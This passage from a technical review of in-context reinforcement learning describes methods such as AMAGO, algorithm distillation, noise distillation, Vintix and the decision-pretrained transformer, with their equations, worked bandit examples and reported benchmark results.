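Bauer and colleagues compared three kinds of memory in agents of equal total size. The Transformer-XL performed best, while the plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand. A recurrent network that could attend to 64 of its own past states, saved at every eighth step, achieved most of the transformer's performance. The ability to look up specific moments from the past therefore mattered most. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the work that led to the Adaptive Agent, compares the transformer's task to translation, with the record of past steps as the source text and the next action as the output.

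Among transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters, larger ones scored higher after the same number of steps. The gain was greatest when agents had many episodes and on the tasks where they did worst. With equal computation, however, the best size was about 57 million parameters. The same amount of computation allowed 97 billion steps for the smallest agent but only 5 billion for the largest, which spent 4 billion of them copying its teacher. This comparison put the largest network at a disadvantage, and most of its computation went to choosing actions one step at a time, which the software may have done inefficiently. When Bauer and colleagues counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks again scored higher.

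A longer memory also helped, even with the same amount of computation. Scores after five episodes kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, although five episodes last at most 1,500 steps. This is probably because the transformer can use a step it has saved directly more easily than information that has passed up through several layers.

Agents trained on lifetimes of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Bauer and colleagues raised the training maximum to 24 episodes and quadrupled the memory's reach to 7,200 steps. To avoid extra computation, they had a recurrent network summarise the recent past at every step and stored only every fourth summary in the transformer's memory. The new agents continued to adapt for more than 30 minutes of play. The longer training lifetimes made the biggest difference, and they helped even without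 the longer memory. The longer memory did not help on its own, because training had not taught the agent to use it.

### Training on stored experience

The Adaptive Agent's code and environment are not public, and few laboratories could repeat a five-week run on 64 chips. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) set out in *AMAGO* to make the approach work at a smaller scale with open code. Their agent trains off-policy, learning from a store of past experience that includes data from older versions of itself. It can therefore use each lifetime many times, whereas RL² learned only from newly collected ones.

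Earlier off-policy agents usually had separate memory networks for the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts the return. They also maintained slowly updated copies of these networks, so each weight update required several passes over a long history. AMAGO uses one transformer with two small output networks and trains them all together in a single pass. This arrangement had a reputation for instability. One cause is that an agent with a long history may learn to retrieve a single crucial step, which drives the match scores in attention to extreme values. Grigsby and colleagues changed the transformer's internal scaling to prevent this.

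According to Grigsby and colleagues, instability had limited nearly all such methods to a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 0.99, the value at which exploring was never worthwhile in the example with two doors. AMAGO learns values and policies for many discount factors at once, so that the transformer gets a useful signal from short horizons while long ones are still hard to predict. When it acts, it normally uses a $\gamma$ of at least 0.999.

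On 39 memory tasks from the POPGym benchmark, AMAGO's average score was 0.95, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest results of the earlier methods. On the nine tasks that depend most on recall, it scored 0.999, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier recurrent agent. The performance of a version with the shared transformer but without the other changes collapsed on 9 of the 39 tasks. In a corridor task, where the agent has to use information from the first step at the last one, AMAGO succeeded at every length up to 10,000 steps, the limit set by the graphics card's memory.

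On simulated robot-arm tasks that need only a short history, success on held-out tasks fell slightly as the context grew, although success in training hardly changed. Grigsby and colleagues suspect overfitting.

Stored experience also helps when rewards are rare. Suppose the instruction is "collect wood, make a table, make a pickaxe", and the agent collects wood, fails to make a table and later drinks water. AMAGO can relabel the record as an attempt at "collect wood, drink water", recompute the rewards and learn from a success. This relabelling was crucial in mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, because an untrained agent almost never reached the places it was sent to.

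### Tasks with different reward scales

Another problem arises when a single agent learns many unrelated tasks whose rewards differ in scale. If the critic's prediction is 10 per cent too low, the squared error is 0.01 when the true return is 1 and 10,000 when it is 1,000. Training then concentrates on the tasks with large returns. Designers can rescale each task's rewards by hand, but only if they label the tasks for the training program, and an agent meant to work out its task from experience should not depend on such labels.

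Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, turned both losses into classification problems. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of bins along a compressed scale of returns. If a target of 3.4 falls between bins at 3 and 4, the correct answer is 60 per cent on the lower bin and 40 per cent on the upper. The loss now depends on the probabilities and hardly at all on the size of the numbers. The actor imitates its own stored actions, but only those that the critic rates above the current policy's average:

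$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}=-\mathbb{1}\left[A(h_t,a_t)>0\right]\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the transformer's summary of the history and $A$ is the estimated advantage. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an advantage of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 1,000.

To check that scale was the problem, Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on five video games, then multiplied the rewards of the easiest game by 100 and divided those of another by 10. Agents with the old losses recovered most of their performance in the easiest game but failed to improve in the other four. Agents with the new losses were much less affected. On 45 kinds of robot-arm task, with three episodes per lifetime, AMAGO-2's success rate after 100 million steps was more than double that of the original RL² baseline.

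Those 45 kinds of task were the training tasks, and Grigsby and colleagues think 45 is too few for an agent to learn to adapt to new kinds. They also gave agents two attempts at gridworld tasks with written instructions, and the agents benefited from the first attempt on only a small set of these tasks. AMAGO-2 makes it easier to train one network on a wide mixture of tasks, which broad adaptation probably requires, but its results give little evidence about whether such training leads to broad adaptation.

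### Contexts of 64,000 steps

A robot may need hundreds or thousands of steps to find one object in a house, so a context of a few thousand steps holds very few episodes. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in simulated houses to find up to 80 small objects one after another, with each search as a new episode. The objects lay in random places, so an agent could not rely on general knowledge of where people keep things.

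ReLIC trains on-policy, using only fresh experience, which is very slow when lifetimes are long. An ordinary navigation agent updates its weights after every 128 steps in each copy of the simulator and needs about 50,000 updates. Elawady and colleagues estimate that it would need about six billion steps if it had to finish a long lifetime before each update. Their estimate corresponds to roughly 4,000 steps per copy between updates. With the full 64,000 steps between updates, the total would be about 100 billion, as many as DeepMind used.

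One solution is to update the weights during the lifetime. With a lifetime of 4,000 steps and four updates, for example, the agent trains after 1,000 steps, then after 2,000 with the first 1,000 still in its context, and so on. Each partial update applies the loss only to the newest 1,000 steps, and the update at the end applies it to all 4,000.

ReLIC also changes the attention mechanism. Softmax forces the attention weights to add up to 1, so the network has to attend to something even when nothing in its record is relevant, as with hundreds of nearly identical views of a corridor. ReLIC adds a few learned keys and values that don't belong to any step, so the network can attend to these instead. They add less than 0.05 per cent to the policy's parameter count, which is only 4.5 million. The policy works on top of a separate, frozen vision network.

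In unfamiliar houses, ReLIC found objects more reliably and by shorter routes as its context grew to 64,000 steps, while the other in-context agents that Elawady and colleagues tested hardly adapted. Both of the changes ReLIC introduced were necessary. However, the robot's movements work the same way in every house, so it mainly needs the long context to remember places, whereas an agent in XLand also has to discover rules.

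Full attention takes a lot of compute at these lengths because every step can attend to every earlier one. A context of 1,800 steps involves about 1.6 million pairs of steps, and one of 64,000 about two billion. *METTA* (October 2026) replaces attention over the full history with test-time-training layers, whose memory is a small set of weights that the layer adjusts as it processes the history. It reports better adaptation in locomotion, manipulation and navigation, with fewer repeated routes across episodes. METTA is a borderline case of in-context reinforcement learning, since part of the network changes during a lifetime, even if the change serves as memory. Researchers have also applied cross-episode training to language models, as in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026).

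### A simulator instead of a dataset

All these agents produce their own training data, so they don't need records of skilled behaviour and aren't limited by the quality of such records. The objective also rewards fast learning directly. When Grigsby and colleagues compared AMAGO with their own implementation of algorithm distillation on a task with a hidden key and door, algorithm distillation needed several thousand more steps to reach its final performance. A plausible explanation is that it had learned to imitate records of slow learning, whereas AMAGO had trained to maximise the reward within the time available. However, the comparison covers only one task, and AMAGO's developers ran it.

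The method needs a simulator that can generate many tasks and reset each one exactly. A company that has years of logs from a factory but no good simulation of it cannot use the method as it stands. Even with a simulator, training takes a lot of compute and is fragile. RL² is sensitive to its initial weights, and DeepMind's largest transformer failed when trained without a teacher.

The objective also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best learner. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions under which the learned algorithm approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, the best possible one given the task distribution: the network must be flexible enough to represent that policy, and training must find the global optimum. Duan and colleagues separated these conditions on the bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where RL² had earned about 25 points less than the Gittins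 index. They trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance, which showed that the network could represent the better strategy but reinforcement learning had not found it.

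## Training by imitating another agent's learning history

The network that matched the Gittins index learned by copying recorded runs and never had to discover a strategy through reward. Laskin and colleagues turned this approach into a general method, algorithm distillation, in which the transformer copies a reinforcement-learning algorithm while that algorithm is still learning. The method has four steps:

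1. Run a source algorithm from scratch on many training tasks.
2. Save the whole learning history of each run.
3. Train a transformer to predict the source's next action from a stretch of history that spans several episodes.
4. Freeze the weights and let the transformer act on a new task. It starts with an empty context and fills it with its own observations, actions and rewards.

### Why copying a learner can teach learning

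The training loss is the usual one for predicting the next item in a sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

The training data consists of $N$ learning histories of $T$ steps each. At step $t$ of history $n$, the transformer takes the current observation $o_t$ and the record $h_{t-1}$ of everything before it, and assigns a probability to the action $a_t$ that the source took. Full histories are too long for the context, so in practice training uses random stretches of them. The loss has no term for return, and rewards enter only as part of the record.

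In Dark Room, the source moves almost at random early in a history. The best possible prediction gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, for a loss of $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, per step. Late in the history, the source walks straight to the goal. A network that has identified the goal from the record can give the right move a probability of 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.11. To get a low loss over the whole history, the network therefore has to infer from its context both how competent the source had become and where the rewards were.

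The transformer also has to predict small improvements in the source agent's policy. The source agent keeps updating its weights, so its next action tends to come from a slightly better policy than the one that produced the episodes in the context. On a new task, the transformer acts on this kind of prediction and plays a slightly better episode. That episode enters the context, and the next prediction builds on it.

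### Testing the copy

Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 learning histories of the source algorithm A3C on the Dark tasks. In one of these, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and each brings a reward of 1, given only once. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which makes 6,561 tasks, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. For Watermaze, a three-dimensional arena with a hidden platform, they recorded 4,000 histories of another algorithm, DQN. The agent sees Watermaze through a first-person camera and can use the coloured patterns on the walls to find its way back.

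The transformer was trained with five random seeds, and each trained model was tested with 20 more. RL², trained for a billion steps, served as an approximate upper limit. Algorithm distillation matched RL²'s final performance on the Dark tasks and came within 13 per cent of it on Watermaze.

The control was expert distillation, which uses the same transformer and equally long contexts but trains only on episodes from experts. Its performance stayed flat or got worse in Dark Room, Dark Room's harder variant and Watermaze. An expert already knows where the goal is, so the training data contained no examples of searching for it. The control did improve slightly in Dark Key-to-Door. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the random starting positions, which sometimes put the agent next to the key, so it finds the key without searching. A long context is therefore not enough, and the training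 data also has to include episodes from when the source agent was still learning.

The context still has to be long enough. In a test of different lengths, improvement first appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. One episode is enough to help because, at the start of a new episode, the context contains most of the previous one. Laskin and colleagues name the test environment as Dark Room (20-step episodes) in their text but as Dark Key-to-Door (50-step episodes) in the plot's caption, so near-optimal learning required a context of either 40 to 80 steps or 100 to 200.

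The number of training tasks also mattered. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on test tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat but performed poorly overall. Transformers trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks performed best, so the method needed a substantial share of the possible tasks even for a small grid with two hidden objects.

### Learning faster than the source

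The transformer needed much less experience of a new task than its source did, partly because the source used many actors, copies of the agent that play in parallel and contribute to the same weight updates. A3C had 100 actors and DQN had 16. Suppose, for illustration, that A3C needs 100,000 episodes to master a task, or 1,000 per actor. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, so a single history shows an agent mastering the task in 1,000 episodes and omits the other 99,000 that contributed to its improvement. A transformer that reproduces this history also masters the task in about 1,000 episodes, without the other actors' experience.

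Designers can also drop episodes from the histories so that they show faster learning. Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single actor on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. Each history then showed the same progress in 200 episodes, and the transformer trained on these histories learned much faster than A3C.

These comparisons count only experience on the new task. The source starts every task from scratch, whereas the transformer has already trained on thousands of histories from the same family of tasks. The source also ended with slightly higher scores, although it needed a separate set of weights for each task.

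### Making up the learning histories

The transformer trains on stored data, so it does not need its own simulator. But few organisations have suitable data. Factory logs mostly record people and machines that already do their jobs well, and expert distillation failed on data of that kind. Recording new histories requires training a separate agent on every task, which is why XLand-100B took 50,000 GPU hours to produce.

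*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the learning agent with a demonstrator whose actions become less random over time. At each step, the program takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the demonstrator's action otherwise. The probability starts at 1 and falls after every step, so that returns rise as they would in a real learning history.

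Transformers trained on these artificial histories learned to find new goals in Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and Watermaze. They even did so when $\varepsilon$ never reached zero, so that the best policy in the data earned only about 40 per cent of the optimal return in Dark Room and 50 per cent in the other two:

| Environment | Average return of the best policy in the data | Average return of the transformer |
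|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

These gains are impressive, but the demonstrators in the first two environments were programs with access to the goal's location, and their data was poor only because of the added noise. Random errors go in all directions while the intended moves lead towards the goal, so a network that favours the most probable move can filter out much of the noise. Data from a demonstrator that consistently made the same mistakes would probably be harder to improve on.

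The method also failed when the data contained too few successes. In Dark Key-to-Door, the transformer still beat its demonstrator when returns in the training data reached 30 per cent of the maximum. When they reached only 15 per cent, it learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, which the demonstrator had rarely reached.

The pace of improvement in the data also mattered. With the amount of data held constant, histories in which the noise faded over 2,000 episodes gave the best results. Fading it over 200 episodes probably left too little exploration to learn from. Over 4,000 or 10,000 episodes, the improvement may have been too gradual to show up in a context of limited length.

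Noise distillation also raises doubts about the name "algorithm distillation", because its training histories contain no learning algorithm to distil. The demonstrator in Dark Room knew the goal from the first step and never learned from reward. To predict its actions, the transformer only had to infer the goal from the history and move towards it. This task inference was enough to produce rising returns, so rising returns alone cannot show that a transformer trained on real learning histories has acquired the learning rule of the agent that produced them.

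### Getting rid of the source's slowness

A transformer that faithfully imitates its source algorithm also copies that algorithm's inefficiency. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, attribute this to the source's small weight updates. PPO, a common source algorithm, is designed to keep its policy from changing abruptly. After it first finds the goal in Dark Room, it may need many more updates before it goes there reliably, and a transformer trained on its histories learns to make the same detours. This is consistent with the comparison by Grigsby and colleagues, in which algorithm distillation adapted thousands of steps later than AMAGO.

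Son and colleagues added a second task to the training. Their transformer also predicts what each action will lead to:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\sum_{n,t}\log g_\theta\left(r_t,\,o_{t+1},\,R_t\mid o_t,\,a_t,\,h_{t-1}\right)$$

The new term covers the reward $r_t$, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the total reward $R_t$ still to come in the episode, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The result of a step to the left does not depend on how slowly the source learned, so the predictions of rewards and observations need not reflect that slowness. To act, the agent proposes several actions, predicts their consequences and takes the first step of the most promising path. In Dark Room it looks up to eight steps ahead and keeps the ten best paths at each stage. For robot-arm tasks it compares ten candidate actions one step ahead.

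The gains in Dark Room came from planning. A transformer that learned to predict consequences but did not plan with those predictions performed about as well as one that had not learned to predict them. On the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, the benefit depended on the method to which planning was added. Son and colleagues added it to algorithm distillation and to the In-Context Decision Transformer (IDT), which imitates learning histories through high-level decisions that each guide ten actions. They tested both methods on new object and goal positions. The table gives the success rates in per cent for all 50 tasks and for four that show how much the effect varied.

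| Task | Algorithm distillation | With planning | IDT | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 50 tasks | 68 | 69 | 75 | 80 |
| Hammer | 8 | 52 | 22 | 10 |
| Drawer-Open | 26 | 62 | 46 | 90 |
| Coffee-Pull | 88 | 42 | 78 | 90 |
| Dial-Turn | 76 | 30 | 76 | 94 |

Planning gave algorithm distillation large gains on some tasks and large losses on others, which almost cancelled out. This is possibly because the planner looks only one step ahead on these tasks, which works only where actions with a high immediate reward are also good in the long run. IDT benefited more consistently. On a harder test, with ten training tasks and five different kinds of task for testing, planning raised IDT's success rate from 36.7 to 46.9 per cent.

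Planning takes more computation. In Dark Room, it increased the number of arithmetic operations needed to choose an action from about 6 million to 2 billion. Son and colleagues consider this negligible on a modern graphics processor, which is fair for a network this small, but the extra computation would matter more with a large network or a robot that has to react quickly.

The choice of source algorithm mattered much more than planning. When trained on histories from PPO, IDT succeeded on 95 per cent of attempts to pick up an object and place it at a target. With histories from SAC, it succeeded on 17 per cent, and planning raised this only to 20 per cent. Son and colleagues had not tuned SAC for these tasks. Users of the method therefore still have to get ordinary reinforcement learning to work well before they have histories worth imitating.

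### Selecting better histories

It is also possible to leave the transformer alone and improve its training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give each history two scores:

$$\text{Improvement}=\frac{\bar R+(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}},\qquad \text{Stability}=1+\frac{\bar R_D}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average return of the episodes in the history, $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are the history's highest and lowest returns, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest return available on the task. $\bar R_D$ is the average change in return from one episode to the next, counting only decreases, so it is negative.

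A history with returns of 0, 4, 10, 8 and 16 out of a possible 16 has an improvement of (7.6 + 16)/32, or 0.74. Its single drop of 2 gives it a stability of 0.88, so its total is 1.61. A history that stays at 8 throughout has an improvement of 0.25 and a stability of 1, for a total of 1.25. For each task, the filter always accepts the history with the highest total, never accepts the one with the lowest, and accepts the rest with probabilities in between. It goes through the histories repeatedly until the filtered dataset is as large as the original, so good histories can appear several times.

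On four Dark tasks, filtering raised algorithm distillation's average test return by 1.8 to 25.1 per cent, with a mean of 8.8. When random agents had produced 30 per cent of the histories, the mean gain was 27.8 per cent and the gain in Dark Room was 90.7 per cent. On eight robot-arm tasks, the mean gain was 11.7 per cent for algorithm distillation and 46.2 per cent for the version with planning. Two of these 16 results were losses, of 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the smallest gains and losses may be due to chance. The large gain with random agents is more convincing. It is also expected, because a history without progress gives the transformer nothing useful to imitate.

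The stability score has a drawback if the task can change during a lifetime. When a goal moves, an agent's returns drop until it finds the new one, and the filter would give this history a lower score. Run and Ding warn that histories from unchanging tasks may teach a model to keep relying on behaviour that once earned high returns. They recommend that filters preserve the moments that show when old experience is no longer valid.

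### New sets of actions

Algorithm distillation also assumes that the available actions never change. The last layer of the transformer has one output per action, and training ties each output to a meaning, such as "left". Swapping the controls makes those meanings wrong, and a new action has no output. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) found that training on shuffled controls did not solve the problem.

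Their version, Headless-AD, removes the last layer. At every training step, the program gives each action a new random list of numbers, called an embedding, and puts the embeddings of all available actions at the start of the context. The transformer outputs a list $\hat a$ of the same length, and the program compares it with each action's embedding $e_i$:

$$P(a_i)=\frac{\exp(\hat a\cdot e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat a\cdot e_j)}$$

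An action is more probable the closer the match with its embedding. Because the embeddings keep changing during training, the network cannot memorise what each one means and has to learn it from the effects recorded in its context. The embeddings are also at right angles to one another, so a closer match with one action does not create a closer match with another.

Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it on bandits with up to 50. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling, the source algorithm, scores 1, Headless-AD scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Without the list of available actions at the start of the context, it scored 0.55 with 50 arms. In a version of Dark Room where each action is a sequence of three moves, Headless-AD was trained on 50 actions and tested on sets of up to 125, including actions it had never used.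 Its success rate averaged 87 per cent over all the sets.

If there are more actions than dimensions in the embeddings, some embeddings will overlap. These test environments are also simple. Sinii and colleagues point out that an agent that learns what actions do by trying them might carry out a harmful one before it learns that it shouldn't.

### One model for 87 tasks

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) combined algorithm distillation with artificial histories on a much larger scale. It trained one 300-million-parameter transformer on 87 tasks, including robot-arm manipulation, walking and running with simulated bodies, two-handed manipulation and industrial control. Actions in these tasks are continuous quantities such as forces, so the program mixes the demonstrator's action with random noise instead of choosing between them. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, for example, the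 result is 70 per cent the demonstrator's action and 30 per cent noise. The dataset has 1.6 million episodes, and the context holds 8,192 steps.

Vintix receives no task label, but it has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions, which narrows down the possible tasks. To make the model rely on its context, Polubarov and colleagues put rewards and observations on common scales, so that it could not easily recognise a task from the size of the numbers.

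On its training tasks, Vintix started from an empty context, improved over successive episodes and came close to the demonstrators' performance. It also clearly outperformed two earlier multi-domain agents, JAT and REGENT, in the two domains all three shared. But because Vintix had trained on these tasks, it could have improved just by identifying which one it faced.

The model had mixed results in tests outside its training set. When Polubarov and colleagues changed gravity and viscosity in the walking and running tasks to values not used in training, it still came close to the demonstrators but needed more episodes. In industrial control, new settings slightly lowered its final performance. On entirely new manipulation tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that it cannot yet handle significantly new tasks. A training set of 87 tasks may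 be too small, since algorithm distillation needed more than 151 to perform well in Dark Key-to-Door, even though all the tasks there are of one kind.

A successor, *Vintix II* (2026), instead presents the decision-pretrained transformer as the scalable method. This model learns to predict the best action rather than the action that a learning agent took next.

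## Training to predict the best action or its value

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, which needs no learning histories. Its training examples come from four steps:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution.
2. Collect some experience of it by any means, such as random moves.
3. Pick a state at random (the query state) and label it with the best action there.
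4. Train the transformer to predict this label from the query state and the experience.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log M_\theta\left(a^{*}\mid s_{\text{query}},D_j\right)\right]$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, $M_\theta$ gives the model's probability for it, and $D_j$ contains the first $j$ of the $n$ recorded steps. The sum makes the model predict the same label again after each step, so it learns to work with a little experience as well as a lot. If a record from Dark Room includes a reward, the model can tell which way to go from any cell. If it doesn't, several directions could be right, and the model gets the lowest loss by dividing its probability among them.

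The trained model can use the same weights with or without an existing dataset from a new task. If it has a fixed dataset, it reads the records and takes the most probable action at every step. Otherwise, it starts with an empty context, samples each action according to its predicted probabilities, and adds every finished episode to the context.

### Why a perfect predictor explores

The loss contains no reward for exploring. Exploration comes from sampling, because the model's probabilities express its uncertainty about the task.

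Take a bandit with two arms, A and B, and suppose that each arm's payout probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Arm A has paid 3 times in 4 pulls and arm B once in 2. Starting from a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives each arm a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. That makes Beta(4,2) for A, with density $20p^3(1-p)$, and Beta(2,2) for B. The probability that B is the better arm is

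$$P(p_B>p_A)=\int_0^1 20p^3(1-p)\left[1-(3p^2-2p^3)\right]dp=\frac{2}{7}$$

where the square bracket is the probability that B's payout exceeds $p$.

Suppose that training covers a very large number of such bandits. Among those that produced exactly this record, B is the best arm, and therefore the label, in 2/7 of cases. A model that gives B a probability of $q$ has an average loss of $-\frac{2}{7}\log q-\frac{5}{7}\log(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q=2/7$, where it equals 0.60. A model that put 99 per cent on A would have a loss of 1.32. A perfectly trained model therefore gives B a probability of 2/7, and when it samples its action, it picks B 2/7 of the time.

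Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, makes the same choice by a different procedure. It draws one payout probability from each arm's Beta distribution and pulls the arm with the higher draw, which is B with probability 2/7. The transformer behaves identically without having to compute a Beta distribution. If B then failed twice more, its distribution would become Beta(2,4) and the chance of pulling it would fall to about 10 per cent.

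Posterior sampling is a good strategy but not always the best one. In the example, arm A's expected payout is 2/3 and B's is 1/2. Exploring on the last pull has no benefit, but the sampler still chooses B 2/7 of the time, which lowers its expected payout on that pull by about 0.05. An agent trained by RL² for a known number of pulls could learn to stop exploring near the end.

### One hypothesis per episode

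In tasks with many steps, posterior sampling draws one hypothesis about the task at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for it until the end. A model that samples a new action at every step may keep switching between hypotheses. If the goal is equally likely to be five cells to the left or five to the right, an agent that commits to one side reaches a candidate cell in 5 steps, while one that flips a coin at every step needs 25 on average.

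For their theorem, Lee and colleagues change the training slightly by also giving the model a sequence of other states from the same task, each labelled with its best action. When the model acts, this sequence instead contains the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. A first step to the left then counts as evidence that left was the best action, which rules out the goal on the right, so the model keeps going left. Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal model of this kind produces each possible episode with the same probability as posterior sampling does. Bandits don't need the change, since an episode is a single pull. They call the model they tested on navigation, which lacks the change, a practically convenient approximation.

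Committing to one hypothesis can also waste time. In the 9-by-9 Dark Room, a posterior sampler picks one possible goal, walks there and waits, because that would be the best policy if the goal were there. It checks 4.5 cells on average in its first episode, while the methodical searcher checks 20 by sweeping a block of cells. Posterior sampling never produces this sweep because it is not the best policy for any single goal, but reinforcement learning over a lifetime can discover it.

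### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that this distribution covers every situation the model will encounter, and that whoever collected the experience had no private knowledge of the task. If a demonstrator who knew the best arm had pulled arm A four times, those pulls would be evidence for A regardless of the rewards. A model trained on such demonstrations would learn to use this evidence, which posterior sampling ignores. Under the theorem's conditions, records from a good algorithm and from random moves lead to the same ideal model, as long as both cover the same possibilities.

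Because the ideal model matches posterior sampling, it inherits that method's regret guarantee. For tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its expected regret after $H$ episodes of $T$ steps is at most

$$\tilde O\left(C\,T^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AH}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves the bound on the average regret per episode. This describes long-run growth and is of little use for predicting performance in a small room. With $T=20$, $S=81$, $A=5$ and every omitted factor set to 1, the bound exceeds the most that an agent could possibly lose until it has played more than 600,000 episodes.

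The factor $C$ limits how much more probable any task may be in testing than in training. If a test task has zero probability in training, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Taken literally, this excludes held-out goals, unless one treats the training goals as a sample from a wider distribution and assumes that the network has learned all of it. The theorem therefore describes task inference, in which the model identifies which task from a known family it faces, and does not cover unfamiliar kinds of task. Experiments are needed to determine whether real trained models sample from a posterior at all.

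*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) analyses the regret of a supervised model that imitates an expert imperfectly. According to the summary in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the analysis divides this regret into three parts, which come from limited training data, the transformer's limited ability to represent the expert, and the expert's own shortcomings. More data reduces only the first part. If the expert acts at random, the model can't learn from it which actions are better, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

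### Results in bandits and navigation

Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer on bandits with five arms and noisy rewards, then tested it on 200 new ones. When it chose arms based on fixed datasets, it did as well as Thompson sampling and clearly better than picking the arm with the highest average reward. When it collected its own experience over 500 pulls, its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB. It also coped with noise levels absent from training and with rewards that were always 0 or 1.

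In a second test, each of ten arms had two hidden features that determined its average reward, so pulling one arm also gave information about the others. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores this structure, collected the experience for training. The transformer still learned to use the structure. It had much lower regret than Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, an algorithm that is given the features in advance. Unlike Thompson sampling, however, the transformer was trained with labels that identified the true best arm.

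The navigation experiment used a 10-by-10 Dark Room with 100-step episodes, 80 training goals and 20 held-out goals. Given a record of random moves with an average return of 1.1, the model got a return of 61.5 on held-out goals. An agent that knew the goal would get at least 83. The shortfall probably comes from records in which the random moves never reached the goal, because the model took a direct path whenever the record included it.

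Starting without data, it found the goal in fewer episodes than algorithm distillation and ended with higher returns than RL². The comparison was uneven. The transformer trained by algorithm distillation had a context of 100 steps, or one episode, although Laskin and colleagues had found that near-optimal learning requires a context of two to four episodes. RL² used a recurrent network with 32 units and trained for only four episodes per lifetime.

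The model also did better than both in Miniworld, where the agent sees a room through a camera and must find out which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. But all four Miniworld tasks appeared in training, so success only required identifying the right box. A harder test kept the goal in one corner but assigned the five actions to different movements in each task. From 100 recorded steps, the model worked out the best policy for all 20 held-out assignments.

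### Who knows the best action?

These methods depend on having labels for the best action or its value. In a bandit simulation, the program can identify the best arm from the payouts it set. In Dark Room it can compute the shortest path, and in AnyMDP's random decision problems it can work out the best action from the table that defines each task. Nobody has such a table for a factory or a hospital. Knowing the best action in every training situation would mean having already solved the training tasks.

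Lee and colleagues also replaced the perfect labels with the choices of agents trained by PPO. They trained one agent for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 goals, then used its final policy for the labels and its earlier attempts for the contexts. This model was about as good as the original and still better than algorithm distillation on the same data. The labels can therefore be slightly wrong, but this version again needs a separate run of reinforcement learning on every training task.

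Training can also correct for the habits of whoever collected the data. *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) trains on recorded actions but gives more weight to those the collector rarely chose. If the collector went left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, each step to the left gets a weight of 0.625 and each step to the right 2.5, so both directions count equally overall. The model also receives a signal indicating whether the episode beat all previous ones on that task. At test time this signal is always set to "yes", to prompt actions typical of a new best attempt. The method doesn't require learning histories or best-action labels, but it does require the probability of each recorded action. It solved new grid-world tasks in tens of episodes, whereas Dai and colleagues say the earlier in-context method needed hundreds.

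### Learning values from rewards

Value methods get their training signal from the recorded rewards. They learn $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. Training pushes the two sides of this equation together:

$$\hat Q_\theta(s_t,a_t\mid C_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_\theta(s_{t+1},a'\mid C_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The context $C_t$ lets the same cell have different values in different tasks.

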